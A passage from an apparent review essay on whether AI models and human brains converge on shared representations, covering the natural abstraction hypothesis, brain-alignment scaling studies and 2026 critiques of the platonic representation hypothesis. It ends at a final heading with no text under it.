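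Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that information theory doesn't account for how hard something is to compute. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to anyone without the key. Wentworth agreed with this too, and said it had become his main line of work. The 2025 theorem still guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. This is a serious gap for ontology identification, because engineers have to find the function and run it. The theorem does better on another complaint, that earlier results applied only at infinite distances, because it gives explicit limits on the error in finite cases.

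The critics also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, but almost two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major test. He answered that he had run some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and that he cared more about reaching the right answers quickly than about producing a defensible proof. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research agenda, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the theory. It also lists Huh and colleagues' paper among the agenda's outputs, although that paper's experiments came from a different research programme.

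### Brain results in the forum discussions

Supporters of the hypothesis have few experiments of their own, so they have looked to other fields, including neuroscience. The Alignment Forum overview suggested recording a person's brain activity while they think about a concept and comparing it with a neural network's activity. A forum commenter responding to the same idea pointed out that researchers had already found networks to be quite good at predicting brain activity, "suggesting that they are finding some similar abstractions". The commenter linked to three papers, one of them about hearing, and inferred shared concepts directly from the networks' ability to predict brain activity.

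A short LessWrong post makes a stronger case, calling a study by Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions shared by many vision networks are also those that best match human brain activity. The post adds that some of the shared dimensions in later layers seem to represent high-level properties of meaning. Chen and Bonner's result is better evidence than an ordinary brain alignment score because the networks differed in architecture and training task. A single network might match the brain because of something peculiar to its design, but that explanation is less likely for a dimension that many designs share.

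A LessWrong literature review that grew out of a summer 2024 research programme reached a less favourable conclusion: the available data provides only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally converge. The review also pointed out that similar representations in people and AI systems are enough for ontology identification, whatever causes the similarity. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs more evidence because it attributes the similarity to the structure of the world. A match that came only from training on human text could still help engineers find human concepts in a language model.

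Chan, Lang and Jenner cite evidence from animals, which avoids the problem of human text. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle. Such distantly related animals probably share these neurons because detecting edges is useful to almost anything that sees. However, the neurons are arranged in a pinwheel pattern in some animals but not in others, so the similarity does not extend to every detail. An edge is also very different from a concept such as "poison".

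There is little forum discussion of this evidence. LessWrong's tag page for *natural abstraction* lists a September 2024 post by Bogdan Ionut Cirstea on using neural data to find concepts relevant to AI alignment, and shows no comments on it. Wentworth and Lorell's own case for convergence cites the success of human language, interpretable structure inside neural networks, and the similarity between AI models, including Huh and colleagues' results, but does not use brain recordings.

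### What could a brain score test?

A brain score is some evidence about whether people and AI systems use the same summaries. Brain recordings have one advantage here over asking people questions, because they may pick up distinctions that people make without having words for them. A brain score can't show whether the world abstracts well, because that is a claim about physics.

But an encoding model's score does not test the two conditions for a natural latent. Suppose a vision network and a human brain share a dimension that separates dogs from other things. To show that this dimension is a natural latent between the two halves of a photograph, researchers would have to recover its value from each half alone, and show that once the value is known, neither half provides any more information about the other.

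The word "universal" can obscure this difference, because a dimension that many networks have learned need not be redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. For example, photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the frame, and many networks might learn a dimension that depends on this habit, though it carries no information about how dogs or trees are organised.

A low brain score would not refute the theory either. Under the theorem, the translation between two latents can be any function, however complicated, so a linear regression could miss it. The theorem also applies only to agents that make the same predictions about the same observations. A person who has lived with dogs and a network that has seen photographs of dogs do not meet that condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that their concepts will match.

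Chen and Bonner used photographs, which mostly show physical things, so their evidence mostly covers physical concepts. Dogs are a favourable case for redundancy, since the ears, the tail and the bark each identify the animal. Fairness is a harder case, because no single fact identifies it in the same way. Suppose a mother leaves her house to the daughter who nursed her and nothing to her son. You can't tell whether the will is fair from the value of the house alone or the years of nursing alone, and two people who agree about all the facts may still disagree about whether it is fair. What people *call* fair might be closer to a natural abstraction, because it helps to predict who will complain and who will sue. But it varies between cultures, and a system could predict it without sharing any culture's view of fairness.

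AISafety.info makes a similar distinction. It considers any specific conception of value, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but says that some parts of human values, and some of the things they depend on, plausibly are.

There is some evidence that brains and models also agree on abstract words. When people in a scanner made up stories around nouns such as "love", "peace" and "truth", the similarities between the patterns in part of their parietal cortex corresponded to the similarities between the words in computational models of word meaning. However, those models learned from human writing, so the objection about human-made data applies to them too.

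*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that visitors from another planet should discover arithmetic, geometry and cause and effect because they live under the same physics as we do. If they were about our size and acted in similar surroundings, they would probably also have categories like our liquids, containers and tools. According to the essay, they should share more of our concepts, such as money, smiles and promises, if they study Earth or train on human data, as language models have.

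## Do AI systems resemble brains more as they become more capable?

If capable learners converge on the same representations or concepts, AI systems should resemble brains more closely as they improve. Researchers have tested this by comparing brain alignment scores across models of different ability and across stages of a single model's training. Scores usually rise as a weak model becomes a competent one. Whether they keep rising after that depends on the brain area and the measure. In several large studies, they level off while the models keep improving at their tasks.

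### A correlation across 630 models

The strongest evidence for a continuing rise comes from *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of people looking at thousands of everyday photographs. The recordings came from four of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Shen and colleagues used CKA to measure how closely the layers of each model matched 180 regions of the cortex.

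For vision models, performance meant accuracy on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.53 with the brain score, so it accounted for about 28% of the variation in brain scores. For language models, performance meant a composite score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding, which had a correlation of 0.89 with the brain score.

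The language result needs more careful interpretation because the people looked at photographs while the language models read captions. Each model received a human-written caption inside a short prompt, and the researchers recorded its activity at the last token. For example, a person might see a kitchen while the model read "A woman slices bread by a window". A high score therefore means that scenes with similar captions tend to produce similar brain responses. It does not show that the models process language as people do, because the participants were not reading or listening to language in the scanner. The 2026 conference abstract of *Alignment between Brains and AI* accordingly calls the result "visual-semantic alignment".

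Other work on the same recordings suggests that the match may depend on fairly crude information. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) uses RSA to compare 37 models with recordings from all eight people. Language models matched best in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, an area towards the side of the brain that researchers associate with bodies, movement and social perception. Language models scored higher than vision models there, but scored near zero or below in early visual areas and on the underside of the brain.

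A language model's first layer already matched the brain, and its score almost perfectly predicted how high the later layers would score (r = 0.97). Because a first layer has done little to combine the words of a sentence, the match may mostly reflect which things a caption mentions, such as a woman or bread. In Shen and colleagues' data, a mathematics test also correlated with the brain score at 0.76, though it is hard to see why skill at mathematics would help a model represent the things in a caption. Something more general about the models, such as their size, might raise both scores.

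CKA also has problems as a measure. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, gave language models random tokens in place of the sentences that people had read or heard during brain recordings. CKA scored the random tokens about as high as the real sentences, though a sound measure should score them much lower. It also rated untrained models above trained ones. CKA may work better on Shen and colleagues' photographs, since these recordings were of people processing language, but the same control would be needed to find out. CKA scores can also rise just because a model is wider.

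The 36 language models are not independent cases. Many belong to a few families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and some are differently fine-tuned versions of the same model. The correlation is therefore less certain than its confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.94 suggests.

### Does the match come before performance?

Shen and colleagues also followed two families of models through training, MixNet for vision and Pythia for language. In Pythia, the brain score began to rise after 1% of training and levelled off after about 10%, when performance on two language tests was around half its final level. In MixNet, the brain score reached 85% of its maximum after 20% of training, while accuracy rose more gradually. They inferred that brain-like representations "may be a necessary stepping stone" towards higher capabilities.

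The 2026 abstract makes the weaker claim that brain-like representations are an "early-emerging correlate of learning". It reports Granger tests, which check whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of a second series based on the second's own past. Past brain scores predicted later performance more reliably than past performance predicted later brain scores.

The evidence supports only the weaker claim that brain resemblance accompanies better performance, not that it is necessary for it. One of the two language tests, LAMBADA, requires a model to predict the last word of a passage. To do this well, a model must first learn a good deal about grammar and word meaning. That early learning could raise the brain score even if resembling a brain didn't help the model. To show that the resemblance is necessary, researchers would have to suppress it during training and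 find that performance fell.

The same curves are also evidence against a simple link between capability and brain resemblance. After the first tenth of training, the Pythia models kept improving at their tasks, but their overall brain scores stayed roughly level and the scores for their middle layers fell.

### Size, training and the choice of photographs

Comparisons between existing models can't easily show why some match brains better, because the models differ in size, design and training data at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues therefore trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels, varying its size, the length of its training and the type of image (*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, 2025). They compared the models with the Natural Scenes recordings and with magnetoencephalography (MEG)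 recordings. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, with much more precise timing than fMRI.

Training raised the average encoding score from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after 2% of training. Similarity to early visual areas developed first, while similarity to prefrontal areas took far more data. The order of the layers also came to resemble the order of processing in the brain, with early layers best predicting the first responses after a picture appeared and late layers best predicting the later ones.

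Larger models scored higher too, but the differences were small.

| DINOv3 version | Parameters | Average encoding score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fifty-fold increase in model size raised the brain alignment score by about 11%, and each roughly fourfold increase added less than the one before. The score rose most in high-level brain areas, including parts of the frontal lobe.

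To test whether the type of training image matters, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter design on 10 million images each. One copy learned from "human-centric" photographs (public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet), another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain on every measure as they trained, but the copy trained on human-centric photographs finished highest on all of them. It was ahead even in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where one might expect any images with edges and textures to work about as well.

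This looks more like an effect of shared experience than of the world's structure. Images of cells and coastlines also show the real world, so if learning about any large part of reality led to the same representation, the choice of images should have mattered less. Raugel and colleagues suggest that human-centric photographs may lead to higher brain alignment because they resemble what brains are exposed to. All three copies improved, which points to some visual structure common to very different images, though the researchers describe this convergence as partial and place it in early visual areas.

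However, the test favored models trained on everyday photographs, because those were the images people viewed in the scanners. The satellite and cell models had to represent dogs and chairs, which were absent from their training data. A fairer experiment would also scan people while they looked at satellite images. If the satellite model best predicted that brain activity, the advantage would come from training on images similar to those in the test and would provide little evidence about human experience.

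Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument is compatible with the result, because it proves agreement only between learners that sample the same events at the same rates. But this condition makes brain resemblance weaker evidence about capable learners in general. The argument would not cover a system that learned mostly from satellite images, however capable it became.

### Where vision models level off

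In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) compared more than 600 vision models with recordings from four visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT) and with object-recognition behaviour. To separate the effects of model size, data and computation, they controlled how the models were trained. More accurate models matched the behaviour more closely, but the gains in matching the neural recordings tapered off. Extra computation improved the match with IT much more than the match with V1 and V2.

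Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended this to eight sets of recordings. These came from electrodes in macaques and from fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, in people. Scores levelled off in every type of recording. The researchers described the pattern with the curve

S = E − A × (X + 10^λ)^(−α)

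where *S* is the brain score, *X* is the amount of data, computation or parameters, and *E* is the level that the score approaches. The researchers estimate *E*, *A*, λ and α from the data. Suppose that *E* is 0.50, α is 0.3 and a model scores 0.40. If 10^λ is small enough to ignore, ten times as much data roughly halves the remaining gap and brings the score to 0.45. Another tenfold increase brings it only to 0.475.

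Adding training data improved brain alignment scores more than adding parameters. Design affected scores considerably when models had little training. CORnet-S, a network modeled partly on the brain's visual system, did well then, while vision transformers scored lower. With more training, the gap narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP, three widely used types of vision model, reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

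Two models can be equally far from the brain in different directions, just as two towns can each be 50 miles from London and 100 miles from each other. So these similar scores don't establish that the models are converging on a platonic representation.

Noise in the recordings probably does not explain the plateau. Gokce and colleagues adjusted the scores for the noise ceiling, and they still raised them by training a model on brain recordings and photographs together. The match improved on all but one of the sets of recordings they used for this, with no clear sign of levelling off. The model could therefore become more brain-like, even though ordinary training had almost stopped improving the match.

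These results are compatible with Shen and colleagues' correlation of 0.53. If scores rise with capability and then flatten, a sample that includes both weak and strong models will still show a positive correlation.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that, on three benchmarks, the match between neural networks and primate perception and neural responses has levelled off, and in some cases worsened, as the networks have reached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may be using visual strategies that primates don't. This conflicts with Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that the match with behaviour kept improving, so the trend in behaviour may depend on the task.

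A decline is harder to reconcile with the platonic representation hypothesis than a plateau. A plateau could mean that a model has learned nearly everything relevant that photographs can teach it. If the score falls as accuracy rises, improving at the task is making the model less like the brain. Huh and colleagues could reply that labelling photographs is a single task, and that they expect convergence only from systems that do many. This reply is reasonable for a decline among image classifiers, but less convincing for the plateau in DINOv3 and CLIP, because neither model learns simply by sorting photographs into fixed categories.

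### Language models and the language network

The human language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond much more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. They respond little to music or arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared this network with eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points in their training. They used encoding models and tested them on stories or topics left out of the fitting. They took the same number of units from each Pythia model, choosing those that responded most selectively to language, so that larger models would not gain an advantage just by supplying more predictors.

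They also tested two kinds of linguistic ability. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules of a language, for example that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and not "is". Functional competence is the use of language to understand and reason about the world, such as working out how to separate egg whites from yolks. Brain scores followed formal competence more closely, as both rose early in training and then levelled off while functional competence kept improving.

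Larger models did not reliably match brains better. Once models became better than people at predicting the next word, further improvements in prediction no longer came with higher brain scores or a closer match to human reading times. Untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones on new topics, so training accounted for only part of the trained models' scores.

This doesn't mean that language models are becoming less like the brain as a whole. People with damage confined to their language areas can lose much of their language and still reason and do mathematics. If other areas do most of the reasoning, a model wouldn't necessarily match the language network more closely as its reasoning improves. The newer abilities might match activity elsewhere in the brain. Badr AlKhamissi told the online magazine Foom that models' similarity to the brain was "probably" still improving, but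 that researchers were "not 100% sure about it".

Other studies of language models differ on whether larger models match brain activity better. López-Cardona and colleagues describe three in which they did. In one of these, by Antonello and colleagues, the score rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same amount. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

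The evidence on training is also mixed. Hosseini and colleagues, cited by López-Cardona and colleagues, found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount chosen to be realistic for a child, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting text did not improve the match. In another study, of 25 models, training on varied written instructions raised brain scores by 6% on average. A third study found no significant benefit from such training after controlling for model size.

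López-Cardona and colleagues' overall verdict therefore seems too favourable. Raw scores support the prediction that larger and more capable models match brains better, but the support is much weaker when researchers control for the number of units or continue training past the early stages.

### Do models and people share the same dimensions?

An overall score combines many dimensions of a representation, and models and brains may share only some of them. If models are converging on something that brains also represent, the dimensions that recur across models should be the ones that brains share. Chen and Bonner found this in vision models, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports a similar relationship across 162 models. In that study, the most widely shared dimensions captured high-level properties of objects and appeared in models with different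 designs, training tasks and data.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* reports a contrary result, that the pictures producing the most agreement among brains differ from those producing the most agreement among vision models. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding above. Models could share a dimension with brains that accounts for only a small part of either representation, while other dimensions determine which pictures produce the most agreement. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) suggests that this is possible, because the dimensions that people share extend far beyond the few with the most variance. A model could match the largest of these dimensions and still miss most of what people have in common.

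Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that the more similar a brain region's representations were from one person to another, the better vision models matched that region. The relationship was very close (R² = 0.94), so vision models seem to capture much of what people share. But regions with more reliable recordings also showed more agreement between people, so differences in noise probably account for some of the relationship.

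Another person's brain is also a useful standard for judging how closely models resemble a human brain. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla used recordings from eight people, with a different set of pictures for each. They trained a separate encoder on each person's recordings to produce similar vectors whenever that person saw the same picture again. They then searched for rotations that lined up the eight people's vectors, without any information about which pictures corresponded.

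The researchers tested the result on a new set of 515 pictures that all eight people had seen. They could use one person's brain response to a picture to identify another person's response to the same picture 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The best of four AI models reached 51%, even though its regression was trained on matching pairs of pictures and brain responses. The best model reached 29% when the researchers allowed only a mapping that, like a rotation, could not stretch some dimensions more than others.

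The comparison is not quite even, because all eight people's vectors came from the same type of encoder, which may have made them more alike, and the researchers used only the final layer of each AI model. Still, the gap is large, and it is larger when the mapping is more restricted in how it can rearrange the model's representation.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on 14 models trained on EEG brain recordings, using recordings of six people watching three hours of *The Big Bang Theory*. It judged each model by how well its vectors predicted standard features of the EEG signal. Better models agreed more with models from other families, but larger models were not consistently better.

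The researchers also compared the EEG models with models that processed the video or read descriptions of the scenes. Better EEG models agreed more with the language models under CKA, but the nearest-neighbour measure showed no consistent trend. In one comparison with a vision model, raw agreement rose with the size of the EEG model, but it rose about as much when the researchers shifted one sequence in time so that the brain activity no longer corresponded to the pictures. The larger EEG models were apparently more sensitive to the similarity between nearby moments. The study shows some convergence among models of EEG, but it doesn't show that models trained on text or images are becoming more like the brain.

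### How far up the range of capability does the trend go?

Moderately capable models have higher brain scores than untrained or weak ones, in both vision and language. In vision, greater scale raises scores most in high-level areas such as IT, and less in V1 and V2. On some tests, vision models' match with behaviour continues to improve after their match with neural activity has levelled off. In the language network, most of the rise comes early in training, and large improvements in reasoning and knowledge add little to the score. The main evidence that language models keep becoming more brain-like is Shen and colleagues' correlation, which depends on captions and on a measure that failed a basic control on other data.

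None of these studies tested a frontier model of 2026. The largest language models in Shen and colleagues' sample had 72 billion parameters, and AlKhamissi and colleagues' largest had 6.9 billion. Both groups used models with public weights, because computing a brain score requires access to a model's internal activity. Companies rarely give outsiders that access to their most capable systems, though they could run the tests themselves. Without such tests, the claim that the most capable systems are also the most brain-like is an extrapolation from much weaker ones, and it is true only if the plateaus seen among those models do not continue.

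## Does convergence between models survive stricter measurement?

Researchers first measured convergence between AI models and later cited brain similarity as further support. If the convergence came partly from how they measured it, brain scores would support a weaker claim. Several papers from 2026 examine this possibility, and most reuse Huh and colleagues' test on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures, in which the highest agreement between a vision model and a language model was 0.16.

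### How large models score well by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić identify two features of large models that raise similarity scores even between unrelated representations. These features are width (many units in each layer) and depth (many layers).

Width matters because CKA adds up how strongly each unit in one model varies together with each unit in the other. In any limited set of pictures, two unrelated units have a small covariance by chance. CKA squares the covariances, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. If two models have d_x and d_y unrelated units, each with a variance of 1, then the expected total over *n* inputs is

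E‖C‖² = d_x × d_y / (n − 1)

where C is the table of covariances. CKA divides this total by a term for each model's similarity to itself. For independent units and two models of the same width *d*, the chance score works out at about

d / (n + d)

which is close to d/n when there are many more inputs than units. With 1,024 pictures, two sets of random numbers 768 units wide would score about 0.43, and two sets 4,096 units wide would score about 0.80. Units in real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance score, but it still rises with width. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models from the same family on 1,024 pictures, the correction they needed grew with the models' combined width (r = 0.88).

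Greater width also exaggerates real similarity. In a simple mathematical model of two related representations, CKA provably approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the relationship is. RSA is largely unaffected because its chance level stays near zero. The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond. They usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with L_A and L_B layers give M = L_A × L_B comparisons, and the expected maximum for unrelated models satisfies

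E[maximum] ≤ μ + c × σ × √(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures its spread and *c* is a constant. Two 24-layer models give 576 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models give 2,304, which raises the last term by about 10%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller. But larger models tend to be wider, deeper and more capable, so both effects can look like convergence.

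### Correcting the scores with shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how well the models score on mismatched data. They keep the pictures in order and shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a canal might get the caption of a cathedral. Every layer gets the same shuffle. They compute the score for all pairs of layers, keep the highest, and repeat the process several hundred times. The threshold τ is roughly the value that 95% of these shuffled maxima fall below, and the calibrated score is

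calibrated score = max( (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

An observed score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if τ is 0.50, but 0.56 if τ is 0.10. Shuffling before choosing the best layers is important because when the researchers corrected each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, deeper models still scored higher by chance.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' pictures and captions. The table shows how closely a language model's agreement with vision models followed its ability.

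| Measure | Correlation with ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (a version that already removes much of the width effect) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how closely one representation can be rotated onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, on both global and local measures. The growth in global agreement largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some may remain. The result is less damaging to Huh and colleagues than it may sound, because they relied mainly on nearest-neighbour measures, on which agreement still grew.

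Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It holds that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs. Even the distances between close neighbours don't seem to match, since a version of CKA that counted only very close inputs showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. They present their claim as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

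*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, which would leave global convergence an open question. The correction could subtract too much if the highest shuffled score comes from a different pair of layers than the highest real score. The figures for unbiased CKA fit this explanation, because that measure had already removed much of the width effect, yet its remaining trend vanished after calibration. They would also fit a trend that came from searching more layers.

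### From 1,024 pictures to 15 million

Shuffling shows whether two models agree more than chance would predict, but not how detailed their agreement is. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested the level of detail by enlarging the gallery, the set of items in which each model looks for neighbours. The models were DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, an open-weights language model. The queries were always the same 1,024 pictures and captions, while the gallery grew to 1 million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web.

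With ten neighbours per query, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Chance agreement is about k/n, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items searched, so it fell much faster than the measured agreement as n grew.

| Gallery | Score, k = 10 | Chance, k/n | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
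| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |

(Koepke and colleagues give the last ratio as about 800, which matches the chance level for a gallery of 1 million.) Agreement relative to chance was therefore far higher in the larger gallery. But a score can be far above chance even if the models agree only on broad categories. Suppose two models sort 15 million pictures into the same 1,000 equal groups, but choose neighbours within each group independently of each other. Each group has 15,000 pictures, so two lists of ten neighbours would share about 10/15,000 of their entries, or 0.0007. This is 1,000 times the chance level, although the models agree only on the groups. Two identical representations would score 1 in a gallery of any size.

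By the same reasoning, we would expect a score of 0.008 if the models sorted the pictures into the same 12,000 or so groups of 1,250 each, which would be a fairly detailed classification. However, Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches in their examples from the larger galleries were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels. Two models can both match a picture to its near-duplicate without arranging different pictures in the same way.

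A larger gallery makes the test harder for any pair of models, so the researchers also compared models of the same type. As the gallery grew to 1 million, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of items, and two DINOv2 models agreed for 35% to 45%. Agreement between pictures and text fell about fifty-fold, which the larger gallery alone can't explain, because agreement within one type of data fell by half at most.

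In the gallery of 1 million items, better language models also no longer agreed more with DINOv2 about the ten nearest neighbours. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the gallery (10,000 items), agreement stayed about as high as in the small gallery, and better models again agreed more with DINOv2.

### Do the captions leave too much out?

The caption "a red Fiat outside a café" leaves out which way the car is facing. DINOv2's nearest neighbour for the image might be another car in the same pose, while OpenLLaMA's nearest neighbour for the caption might be another Fiat. Both matches are reasonable, so the mismatch might come from information missing from the caption rather than from a difference in how the models organise their representations.

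Koepke and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini write descriptions of around 500 words for the 1 million Wikipedia pictures. The longer descriptions raised agreement, but it still fell as the gallery grew. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped improving once descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between vision and language models had reached 83–92% of its level between vision models, but RSA only 51–58%. These results weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because longer descriptions can still omit things, especially if Gemini tends to overlook the same details at any length.

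A high CKA score can come mostly from a few broad distinctions that two models share, while RSA is also sensitive to differences in the rest. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with only the three largest dimensions of each representation, but fell to 0.55 with all the dimensions included. CKA hardly changed, because those three dimensions carried 80% of its weight.

In another experiment, they paired each caption with 12 pictures instead of one. The nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but RSA and CKA stayed level. DINOv2's list of nearest neighbours had filled with pictures that shared a caption, which could not happen for OpenLLaMA. The score fell because the measure assumes that each picture has one matching text, so this result is weaker evidence about the models.

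The researchers also used 55 language models to check whether Huh and colleagues' trend continues in newer models. When they measured ability with tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic, a line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 worse than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by next-word prediction or common sense (R² of 0.49 and 0.30). The weaker trend in newer models resembles the plateau in several brain studies.

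### Is the surviving agreement local or coarse?

Gröger and colleagues describe the agreement that survives as local, while Koepke and colleagues describe it as coarse. To some extent, both describe the same result. Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, which is local relative to the sample. But in such a small sample, the nearest picture may not be very similar. A picture of an oil tanker will be among the nearest neighbours of a picture of a canoe if no other picture shows a boat. In the gallery of 1 million, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA.

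Researchers disagree more about what the evidence implies for convergence. Koepke and colleagues argue that models converging on one representation should also agree on fine distinctions, but that agreement breaks down when these are tested. They add that the original short captions limited how much agreement Gröger and colleagues could find. With longer descriptions of the same 1,024 pictures, calibrated CKA between vision and language models rose from 0.66 to 0.82. Considerable global agreement can therefore survive calibration, even if it doesn't increase as models become more capable.

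*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the collapse happens at least partly because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the gallery grows. Koepke and colleagues agree that the distances shrink, and say this is why a larger gallery tests finer distinctions. The comparison between models of the same type supports them, because alignment between those models fell much less even though the distances shrank in the same way.

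But one of their own results makes the agreement harder to call "coarse". Within a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of its level between vision models. When they compared only the averages of whole classes, the figure was about 84%. With detailed captions, then, the models came nearly as close to that level within classes as between them. Agreement seems to weaken as the test requires closer matches, without a clear boundary between coarse and fine.

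Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these critiques. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, for openly discussing their disagreements. The weaker hypothesis in the original paper already allows for limited agreement, but leaves open how much the limit matters.

### Relations, distances and attributes

Other papers from 2026 examine what the models have in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up two questions. Nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If the two measures give different results, the cause could be either the local or global scope or the use of exact values.

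To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, and then counted how many links each pair of models shared. After calibration, this score also rose with the models' ability. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally.

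They then gave less credit for a shared link when the models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ )

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models, after rescaling, and τ here sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its credit when τ is 1 and 39% when τ is 0.1. At those settings, the global score kept 83% and 35% of its original value, and the local score kept similar shares. The trend with ability also weakened, which is stronger evidence than the lower scores because some decline is inevitable under a stricter rule. The weaker trend suggests that distances don't match much more closely between better models.

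The claim about global relations is less secure. Across the 204 pairs of models, the spanning-tree score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score, and *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that it mostly repeats agreement about the single nearest neighbour. This is to be expected, because the "global" spanning-tree score is partly a local measure. The link from each item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the minimum spanning tree, and each link can play this role for at most two items, so at least half of the tree's links must be nearest-neighbour links.

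*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that models share attributes. It treats a representation as a sum of a few directions, one for each attribute that applies. A zebra might combine directions for "animal", "striped" and "four-legged". In simplified form,

representation = A × (Z ⊙ M) + noise

where Z lists which attributes an object has, M gives the strength of each, and A holds their directions. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Z is the same for every model, while M and A vary. Two objects with many attributes in common will then be close together in any good model, but their exact distance depends on how strongly each model represents "striped". This would explain why models agree about neighbours and disagree about distances.

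To test the idea, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a representation using only a few active features at a time. The sparse features of two models were often more similar than the original representations were. The representations in language models and text-embedding models were also more similar for common words than for rare ones, as expected if limited data adds noise.

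These results make the proposal plausible, but the model assumes that every system uses the same list of attributes, which is close to what supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis need to show. The objection about human-made data also applies here.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* also suggests that width may make models more alike for a real reason. A wider network has room to keep the directions for different attributes more separate, so they interfere less. Among the 30 models it examined, the directions did overlap less in the wider ones. However, this agreement depends on pairing each picture with its own caption, so correcting for the score on shuffled pairs should leave most of it intact. Both real improvement and chance inflation could contribute to wide models' higher raw scores.

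### Did the brain studies correct for chance?

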